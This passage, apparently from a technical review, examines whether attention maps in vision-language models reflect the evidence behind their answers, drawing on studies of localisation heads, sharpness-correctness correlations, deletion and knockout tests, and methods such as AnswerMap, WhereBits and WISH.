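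To find them, the team ran each VLM on 1,000 pairs of images and phrases and recorded how the last token of the phrase attended to the patches. They kept only heads that gave a sizeable share of their attention to the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then measured how compact each map was. They marked every patch with above-average weight and grouped marked patches that touched. If group $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of the marked patches, the spatial entropy is

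$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

A single group has an entropy of 0. Three groups containing four, two and two patches have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.04. For each pair, the team listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy. They then chose the three heads that appeared on these lists most often. The selection did not use the objects' true positions.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-13B on RefCOCO. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is at least 0.5.

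| How the heads were chosen | Objects located |
|---|---|
| Same heads for all images, by image attention and compactness | 87.2% |
| New heads for each image, by image attention and compactness | 67.4% |
| Same heads for all images, by compactness alone | 31.3% |
| New heads for each image, by compactness alone | 29.8% |

The best result is close to the 87.8% of Shikra-13B, a VLM trained to output boxes. The last row matters most for anyone who trusts a sharp map, because it roughly matches how a person would choose when browsing through the heads for the neatest spot on a particular image. Spots chosen this way would usually be in the wrong place.

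A localisation head can help diagnose an error. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right, the head's map covered both the third and the fourth. But these experiments read locations from the heads without changing their weights, so they do not show that the model's written answers depend on the heads.

### Sharpness and correctness

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tests the common belief that concentrated attention indicates a reliable answer, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments and main figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

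The team averaged the attention from the answer's tokens over all heads in a layer and rescaled the patches' weights to sum to one. One measure of sharpness was the entropy of these weights, which is 0 if a single patch has all the weight and 6.36 if the weight is spread equally over 576 patches. Unlike the spatial entropy above, it does not depend on whether the bright patches touch. The other measure was the number of separate bright areas beyond the first, counting only the patches with the top 30% of the attention.

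Across 3,090 cases, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of bright areas (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. The cases comprised 1,000 POPE questions, 90 open-ended questions and 2,000 questions on counting and spatial relations. Pooling such different tasks could hide a relationship that holds in only one of them, but on POPE alone, sharpness still had an AUROC of only 0.501 to 0.505 across the three models. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

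Mismatches between attention and correctness help to explain the result. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma concentrated its attention on one small area of the dog but wrongly answered "No." About 22% of LLaVA's correct answers came with scattered attention. Most of these were answers to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, for which no single spot contains the evidence.

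Attention weights contain some information about correctness. Mann and colleagues trained a small network on the attention weights of every patch in all 32 layers of LLaVA, with answers labelled right or wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. The network could therefore use much more than the sharpness of the attention. A simpler classifier with 11 summary features, trained on all three models, was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

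Other signals predicted correctness better than attention did. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) reached 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL on POPE, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. On VQA v2.0, PaliGemma's confidence in its output scored 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe. Asking each model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of about 0.8 on POPE, but required ten times the computation.

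The near-zero correlation is for attention averaged over heads, which limits what it shows. Averaging obscures the localisation heads, and an attention sink can make the average look sharp for reasons unrelated to the question. Mann and colleagues also tried keeping only the heads that contributed most to the output, and attention features then explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. But those heads may not be the ones that locate objects, so the sharpness of a localisation head's map might still predict correctness to some extent.

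Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They give no figure for Qwen2-VL. They also give none for hiding a random 30% of patches, so the test shows that the models depended on something in the hidden patches, but not that those patches were the most important ones. The two findings can both be true. If a model always depends on the patches it attends to, hiding them will lower its accuracy even when its attention maps are equally sharp for right and wrong answers.

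### The right region with a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues asked whether VLMs answer wrongly because they attend to the wrong place. They used questions for which people had marked the region containing the evidence. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, tokens inside this region received much more attention than tokens outside it, whether the answer was right or wrong. In some cases the model attended to the relevant text and then replied that the image did not contain the information.

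They then used the attention to improve the answers. With about 100 annotated examples, they chose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence. For each new question, they averaged those layers' maps and smoothed the result. They also replaced any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average. Liu and colleagues attribute such isolated spots to misleading textures, but some may be attention sinks. If $e$ is the final attention score of a pixel, between 0 and 1, and $I$ its original value, the new value is

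$$\hat{I} = (0.5 + 0.5\,e)\, I$$

A pixel with a score of 1 stays as it is, and one with a score of 0 loses half its brightness. The model then answers the question again from the altered picture.

Across eight VLMs and four tasks, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 points. The tasks required reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, where the evidence often takes up a small area. Instructing the models in words to attend to the visual evidence changed the score by less than a point.

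For the two LLaVA-NeXT and two InternVL3.5 models, however, the maps came from Qwen2.5-VL, because extracting attention from the models themselves caused memory problems. Their gains, including the largest, 11.1 points, therefore cannot show that these models had already attended to the evidence. The four Qwen and Gemma models used their own maps and gained 5.5 points on average, so the result does not depend on using maps from another model.

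Where the image is darkened also seems to matter more than the darkening itself. On Gemma3-4B, Liu and colleagues' maps matched the evidence with an AUROC of 0.800 and raised the score by 4.6 points. A rival method's maps matched it barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.512, and raised the score by 1.3 points. The methods differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with randomly placed highlights would be.

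Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The results could also mean that the visual encoder did not capture the evidence well. Darkening the background changes the picture before the encoder processes it, so the encoder may produce better vectors for the highlighted text. A model can attend to the right patch even if that patch's vector does not represent the word clearly.

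Counting provides a simpler example of a model attending to the right place but answering incorrectly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* describes a photograph of three baseball players in which LLaVA's attention formed three separate spots, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

Vision-language models (VLMs) very commonly miscount when a picture shows an altered version of a familiar subject. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects, for instance by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo. Five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every identification and counting question about the original pictures correctly, but their average counting accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures would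 have been correct for the usual version, such as two legs for a chicken.

Vo and colleagues did not measure attention in these tests, so it is unknown whether the models attended to the extra leg. An attention map that highlighted the chicken's legs would look equally sensible beside the answer "2" or "3." The team found that blanking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points. The background was evidently helping to produce the usual answer, although few people would mark it as relevant to a question about legs.

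### Links between patches

A study by Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, found a difference between right and wrong answers where Mann and colleagues found none. It measures attention from one patch to another, instead of attention from words to patches. Two patches count as linked in a layer if one gives the other at least 0.1 of its attention, averaged over heads. For a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?", the relevant patches $K$ are those that overlap the annotators' box around the dog. If $E$ is the set of links, the measure is

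$$\rho = \frac{\text{links in } E \text{ with at least one end in } K}{\text{all links in } E}$$

If a layer has 40 links and 5 of them touch the dog, $\rho$ is 12.5%. The average $\rho$ was 13.1% for 100 correct answers to POPE questions and 4.2% for 100 wrong answers. Xi and colleagues conclude that VLMs misallocate visual attention when they answer incorrectly.

The paper reports no confidence intervals, and its explanation is doubtful. In the token order it describes, the image again comes before the question, so the links between patches are the same for every question about a photograph, and only the set of relevant patches changes. A low $\rho$ may mean only that the object is small, and it cannot mean that the model responded to the question by attending to the wrong place. A larger object covers more patches and so touches more links, and it is probably also easier to recognise.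 Comparing $\rho$ with the share of the picture that the object covers would help separate the effect of size from that of attention. Questions about absent objects also have no box, and counting them as zero would lower the average of whichever group contained more of them.

In the same paper, Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores of selected heads with random noise. When they did this to 30% of the heads in layers 21 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy on a collection of 20 VQA datasets rose from 66.79% to 67.80%. An attention map from one of those heads would therefore show weights that could be randomized without lowering the model's average accuracy.

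This does not mean the models can do without attention in general. Adding noise to every head of those seven layers reduced accuracy to 30.14%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in the early layers (2 to 7) reduced accuracy from 48.71% to 36.34%. Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads for their main results after such trials, so selection partly explains why noise was harmless in those cases.

The noise may also have missed the heads that locate objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two highest-ranked localisation heads are both in layer 14, and the main experiment on that model altered layers 18 to 23. A version covering layers 14 to 25 also did no harm on average, but it changed only the middle 60% of heads in each layer, so it may have left those two unchanged.

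### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a picture has four patches, showing a dog, a tree, grass and sky, and the question is about the dog's collar. One attention map gives 0.97 to the tree and 0.01 to each of the other patches. Its entropy is only 0.17, so it is very sharp, but it is focused on the wrong patch. Another map gives 0.4 to the dog and 0.2 to each of the others. Its entropy is 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39, yet its highest weight is on the dog. The first map therefore scores better on sharpness but worse on location. Neither measure shows whether the dog's patch contains enough detail about the collar, which depends on the encoder and on earlier exchanges of information between patches. Even if the detail is there, the later layers can still produce the wrong word.

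The studies also make different comparisons. Mann and colleagues compare right answers with wrong ones, while Liu and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing relevant patches with irrelevant ones in the same picture. Relevant patches could, for example, receive three times the average attention when the answer is wrong and five times when it is right. The model would then attend strongly to the evidence in both cases, but the amount of attention would still help predict correctness. The result for wrong answers therefore doesn't rule out that the location of attention has some predictive value, and the network that reached 0.725 may have relied on it.

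All the attention measurements come from fairly small models with public weights. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL from 2024, and the versions that Mann and colleagues tested have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found localisation heads in models of up to 13 billion, and Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion. Vo and colleagues tested larger commercial systems, but those were the models of early 2025, so the counting accuracy of 17.05% does not describe the VLMs of late 2026. Outsiders can examine only the answers of commercial models, so they cannot check whether sharpness is equally uninformative in them.

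## Deletion tests on current vision-language models

A deletion test requires only the picture and the model's answers, so anyone can run one on a commercial model. Deletion tests also put different explanation methods on a common scale. In 2026, several teams ran them on VLMs that use image patches. In one experiment, deleting the regions with the most attention did less damage than deleting random ones, while in another it cut accuracy by more than half. The two teams tested different kinds of attention on different kinds of question.

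### Asking about strips of the image

Occlusion, a method from 2014, covers one cell of a grid at a time and scores the cell by how much the probability of the answer falls. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs of the model, one for each cell and one for the intact picture. A high score means the cell was necessary given everything else in the picture. If a shop's name appears on both its awning and its window, covering either one leaves the other readable, so occlusion may give both a score near zero.

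*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that asks instead whether a part of the image is sufficient. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the thing described in the query is present. For a query such as "What is the name of the shop?", the program inserts the question as it stands. It does not wait for the model to write a reply, but takes the scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the first word and turns them into a probability:

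$$p = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

The value of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two strips' probabilities:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. If the third row has a probability of 0.9 and the fifth column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. Sixteen runs, one for each row and column, fill all 64 cells. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a map took 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.80 for occlusion and 0.07 for the attention weights of one layer.

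The shortcut can highlight cells that contain neither object when the query matches two objects. Suppose there is a red mug at the top left and another at the bottom right, and each of the two rows and two columns containing them has a probability of 0.9. The map then has four cells with a value of 0.81, although only two of them contain a mug. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this problem.

Showing a model only one strip also hides the surroundings. Finding the third banana from the right requires counting the bananas further right, which a narrow column does not show. The contents of very thin strips are also hard to recognise. In a trial with 296 descriptions of objects, the maps agreed best with the model's own pointing when the image was divided into six rows and six columns, and hardly at all with 40 of each. Multiplying a map from three rows and columns by one from five worked slightly better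 than any single grid. The two grids share no inner boundaries, so together they divide each side of the image into seven pieces while keeping each strip wide enough to recognise.

The paper argues that the method guarantees reliance on the image, because the question is the same for every strip, so only the picture can make one score higher than another. A check with a different photograph supports this, since the resulting map had no relation to the place where the model had pointed in the original. But the guarantee applies only to the map. The model's ordinary answer comes from a separate run on the whole picture and may still depend on patterns of wording. The deletion test is needed to check whether the map explains that answer.

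### Deleting an eighth of the picture

The team used questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. They reduced every method's map to 8 by 8 cells, covered the parts of the image under the eight brightest cells with grey, and asked the same questions again. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, such as a brand name or a street sign, and GQA contains questions about objects and how they relate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

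| Map used to choose the cells | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 36.8% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

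The paper's conclusion that attention fails the deletion test holds for GQA but is too broad for TextVQA. On TextVQA, deleting the cells with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random cells, and blurring the cells instead of greying them gave nearly the same result. On GQA, attention did no better than chance. Deleting the high-attention cells changed slightly fewer answers than deleting random ones (3.0% against 4.5%), but with 800 questions that is a difference of a dozen answers at most, which is too few to suggest that attention falls on the evidence less often than chance.

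The team also reports a second random control, drawn only from cells that none of the methods had selected. Deleting these cells changed 3.3% of answers on TextVQA and 2.7% on GQA. Attention would narrowly pass on GQA against this control, but the comparison is too easy because it excludes every cell that any method had marked as relevant.

AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less reliable than its lead over attention. On TextVQA, its lead over occlusion was 4.6 points for Qwen3-VL-4B but less than one point for each of the three other models tested, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and InternVL3.5-8B, which is from another model family. AnswerMap's main advantage over occlusion is therefore that it needs only a quarter as many runs.

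The team deleted the entire image to find which correct answers did not depend on it. Deleting only AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that did not. In the second group, deleting random cells changed only 2.4%. Deleting an eighth of the picture can change an answer that stays the same when the whole picture is deleted, probably because the rest of the picture sometimes suggests a different answer. For example, a model asked for the brand of a drink might correctly guess the most common brand without any image, but if only the label is covered, it might read a word from the bottle next to it.

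A large change after a deletion doesn't show that an answer is right, because wrong answers can also depend heavily on a region. On the object-presence benchmark POPE, the model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of these cases the object was absent. Deleting AnswerMap's region reversed 69.5% of these false claims but only 41.0% of the true ones. Random deletions also reversed false claims more often (11.2% against 1.4%), so the model was evidently less confident in them before any deletion.

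The height of the map's peak was more useful here. It separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.833, presumably because no strip looked much like the missing object when a claim was false. On TextVQA, however, the peak could not predict whether an answer needed the image. A strip can clearly contain the object in question even when the model would have given the same answer without the image.

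The paper also tested whether the map could improve the model's answers, by adding a close-up of the brightest region to the picture. This corrected half of the 42 wrong answers on 500 TextVQA questions, but a random close-up corrected 38% of them. The map's close-up also made about 4% of the right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%, a gain of four answers.

### Comparing the map with where the model points

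In its other test, *AnswerMap* compares each map with a location that the model writes. The team asked Qwen3-VL-4B for the coordinates of an object described in words, then measured how often the map ranked the cell at those coordinates above a randomly chosen cell, where chance is 0.5. On 800 descriptions from RefCOCOg, AnswerMap scored 0.824 with its usual grid. Relevance propagation scored 0.656, occlusion 0.649, attention in the last layer 0.464 and attention in the "best" layer 0.380. A random map scored 0.486.

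The team tried the attention of all 36 layers on 200 of the descriptions and picked layer 15 as the best, but strangely it did worse than the last layer. They probably chose it because the average position of its attention correlated better with the model's points across pictures, at 0.224 against −0.036 for the last layer. The score of 0.380 therefore does not show that every layer would fall below chance. The result also does not hold for every model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention in the chosen layer scored 0.634, the highest score among the alternatives to AnswerMap, which scored 0.823.

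Pointing is also weaker evidence about explanation than deletion is. The strips and the request for coordinates both test where the model locates something, so their results will agree if the model locates objects consistently. To answer other questions, such as what a sign says or whether a street looks dangerous, the model does not have to use the place it would point to.

Because AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the first word, it also works on some closed models. The team ran it on GPT-6-sol through its API, with the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank." The usual grid highlighted two trucks that shared the same rows. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the correct truck. This extension to a commercial model is welcome, but the evidence is limited to a few pictures, and the team ran deletion tests only on models with public weights.

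### Which layers to use

The attention maps in these tests came mostly from single layers, without correction for attention sinks. In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the uncorrected average attention of Qwen3-VL-8B peaked at the top-left corner of the picture for 89% of their questions about COCO photographs. The peak fell on the object in question 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a random patch.

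Simply erasing the brightest patches risks removing part of the target. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports cases in which 25% to 86% of the erased patches lay inside the target.

Fu and colleagues instead compare two runs of the model, one with the user's question and one with a generic request to describe the image. Let $P^{t}(n)$ be the share of a head's image attention that patch $n$ receives with the question, and $P^{g}(n)$ its share with the generic request. The patch's score is

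$$d(n) = \log_2 P^{t}(n) - \log_2 P^{g}(n)$$

A sink that takes 40% of the attention both times scores 0. A patch on the dog scores 2 if its share of attention rises from 1% to 4% when the question mentions a dog, although the sink is still ten times as bright on an ordinary map.

The correction helps only in some layers, and these differ between models. To find them, Fu and colleagues separate how much a question changes a head's total attention to the image from how much it changes where in the image the head attends. They found the second effect to be the useful one, because layers where questions shifted attention more within the image generally had maps that located objects better, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 depending on the model. Their method, WhereBits, gives these layers the most weight. For a new model, it needs some sample questions, but no one has to mark the correct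 regions in the images.

The peaks of WhereBits's maps hit the queried object in COCO photographs 72% of the time, compared with 22% for plain average attention. Fu and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, because a map can peak on the object without showing what the answer depended on. They removed cells from the picture in the order given by each map, or restored them to a damaged picture in that order, and tracked the probability of the model's first answer token. They report that WhereBits ranked first on COCO.

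The choice of map also affected accuracy on $V^*$ Bench, which asks about small details in photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 47.6% of the questions correctly from the picture alone. Adding a close-up chosen by average attention left accuracy at 47.1%, and only 2% of those close-ups contained the target. With WhereBits, 54% of the close-ups contained it, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. The attention weights therefore held usable information about location that the usual heatmap did not show. But a WhereBits map shows how the question changed the model's attention, so its success is not evidence for a plain map of the weights.

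### Blocking a head's attention to the image

Covering pixels removes information from every part of the model at once. Attention knockout is more selective, because it leaves the image unchanged and stops chosen heads from attending to chosen tokens. The experimenter sets the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get a weight of zero and the head's other weights increase so that they still sum to one.

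Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, use knockout to decide which heads belong in an explanation of a word. For each head, they ask how much the word's score would fall if the head could not attend to a set $R$ of image tokens. Let $\hat{o}$ be the word's score after the head's layer, computed as if that layer were the model's last. The effect of the knockout is

$$\Delta(R) = \hat{o} - \hat{o}_{\text{blocked}}$$

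Measuring this separately for every head and every word would take far too long, so they estimate it from gradients. Let $A_k$ be the head's weight on token $k$, $G_k$ the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k$ the weighted average gradient over all the tokens the head can attend to, including text. Then

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j \,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

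Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for the weight that moves to the other tokens when one is removed. In the three-region example, the regions had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and gradients of 0.5, 4 and 1, so the weighted average gradient $\bar{G}$ is 1.40. For region B, the formula gives 0.245 × (4 − 1.40) / 0.755, or 0.84, which matches the fall from 1.40 to 0.56 when B is removed. For region A, it gives −1.79, which correctly predicts that removing A raises the answer's score, whereas multiplying attention by its gradient gave A a positive score. The formula is exact here because the example is linear. In a real network it is an approximation, and it ignores what later layers do with the head's output.

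Wahba and colleagues rank the heads by applying the formula only to image tokens that support the word. They keep the heads ranked above the point where the scores stop falling steeply. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, this kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. The final heatmap combines these heads' positive gradients, not their attention weights, after a filter removes isolated bright spots.

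In knockout experiments on six VLMs, blocking the heads that WISH selected affected the predicted words more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. This is partly expected, since WISH selects heads by estimating this effect, but it confirms that the estimate works. In deletion and insertion tests on the images, WISH beat two recent methods, TAM and DEX-AR, in 40 of 48 comparisons.

The deletion results, which the table gives for three of the models, also contain a useful comparison for plain attention. Larger numbers mean the correct word lost more probability as Wahba and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of the image. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, which the word names, while in VQA v2.0 the word answers a question.

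| Model and dataset | Attention | Grad-CAM | WISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA v2.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, VQA v2.0 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQA v2.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention was by far the weakest of the three methods on object naming but came second on question answering. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, WISH was barely better than attention on question answering, and Grad-CAM was better than both. The tests compared the methods with each other, not with random regions, so they cannot show whether attention beat chance. They also show that one dataset or one model is not enough to judge attention.

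WISH also showed that when a model wrote the article in "a horse," the map for "a" already highlighted the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. It complicates word-by-word explanations of captions, because a bright region on the map for one word may be evidence for the next word.

Blocking can also test heads chosen for other reasons, such as the localisation heads, whose influence on the answers was still unknown. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) blocked a similar group, called visual retrieval heads, while VLMs drew boxes around described objects. In the examples shown, attention to the object largely disappeared from the average map, and the predicted box was in the wrong place. This is better evidence that the model uses these heads than a bright spot over the right object in an attention map, at least for tasks whose answer is a location.

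### Attention trained to find the evidence

The result most favourable to attention comes from a model with a purpose-built attention module. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a small network called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Their system, DLR, first writes down what to check in the image. The grounder then attends to the image, guided by that text, and produces 32 vectors, which the language model receives before it continues reasoning. This repeats for each check, so the grounder's attention can follow the steps of the reasoning.

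Training rewarded the grounder for attending to sensible places. A separate vision-language model supplied a reference map, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{ref}}$, for each thing to be checked. A wrong answer earned nothing. For a correct answer, the reward was

$$r = 1 + 0.1 \exp\!\big(-\text{KL}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{ref}} \parallel \mathcal{A}_{\text{grounder}})\big)$$

When the two maps are identical, KL is 0, which gives a reward of 1.1. KL grows as the maps diverge. Withholding the bonus after wrong answers was meant to avoid rewarding attention that did not lead to a correct answer.

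Zhu and colleagues then masked the regions that the grounder attended to most and tested the system on $V^*$ Bench. Accuracy fell by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points. This gap is much wider than the one found for attention in the AnswerMap experiments, and it leaves little doubt that the highlighted regions mattered to the answers.

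It is less clear that the masked regions affected the answers through the grounder's attention. The language model also receives the image in the usual way, and masking a region removes it from both routes. Any map that reliably located the object in question would do well in this test, even one from a detector with no connection to the model. To show that the answers depended on the grounder's attention, Zhu and colleagues would have to leave the image intact and block that attention, as in a knockout.

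The training may also account for only part of the result. Without the bonus for matching the reference maps, accuracy on $V^*$ Bench was 82.6%, only about two questions lower, and the masking test covers only the fully trained system. Random human maps had once produced the same gains as real ones, so repeating the training with shuffled reference maps would be useful. The questions also suit a deletion test unusually well, because when the answer depends on one small object, a well-placed mask removes all the evidence, while a random mask will usually miss it.

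Results for general VLMs are less favourable on medical images. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps for chest X-rays in three ways. It compared their overlap with marked findings against the overlap of shifted and random boxes, checked them against outlines drawn by radiologists, and covered each image one patch at a time on a 16 by 16 grid to see which patches the output depended on. Every VLM failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Specialised training is a plausible reason, but a classifier with a fixed list of findings is also simpler to explain than a model that writes free text.

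### Repeated evidence and the size of the mask

Faithfulness can vary from image to image, even for a single model and method. This is the main point of Song and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*. According to *AnswerMap*, they often found a mode in which no region the model attended to was necessary by itself.

When a shop's name appears on both its awning and its window, a map that highlights only the awning fails the deletion test, because the name is still visible on the window after the awning is deleted. A map that highlights both signs passes. Yet the first map could be the more accurate one, if the model used only the awning in the original image and would use the window only when the awning was gone.

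The size of the mask can therefore change whether a map passes the test. A one-cell mask can't cover all the copies of repeated evidence. AnswerMap's mask of eight cells in 64 may cover both signs if they are small, but not if each fills a quarter of the picture. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports the effect of hiding 30% of the patches, which is more likely to remove all the copies but also removes much of the scene. If the mask is large enough, hiding random patches will also destroy the evidence, and the difference between a good map and a bad one shrinks. Deleting the image in steps, as Wahba and colleagues did, at least shows whether a method's advantage depends on one particular mask size.

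Masks of equal area can also remove different amounts of information. A cell of blue sky contains almost none, while a cell of the same size may hold an entire street sign. Fu and colleagues therefore also measured each deletion by how much data an image-compression program needs to store the missing cells. As a control, they deleted the most detailed cells first, regardless of the question. The AnswerMap experiments lack this control. Text is full of fine detail, so a map that always highlighted detailed areas could beat random cells on TextVQA even if it did not depend on the question. This may explain part of attention's advantage there (18.8% against 8.2%).

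The choice of questions limits how well any map can score on a deletion test. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) randomly removed up to three-quarters of the image tokens in five VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and found that the models lost very little accuracy on a widely used hallucination benchmark. If an answer stays the same after that much random deletion, deleting a few well-chosen patches is unlikely to change it, so even a perfect map would score little better than a random one.

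An answer might survive deletion for at least three reasons. The object may be so large that some of its tokens always remain. The remaining tokens may also contain information about the missing ones, because Lan and Walter removed tokens after the visual encoder had mixed information between patches. Or the model may be answering from the wording of the question. Covering the pixels before the encoder runs would keep their information out of the other tokens, and deleting the whole picture would show which answers don't depend on it. That leaves questions whose evidence appears in more than one place in the picture, for which an experimenter has to delete regions together.
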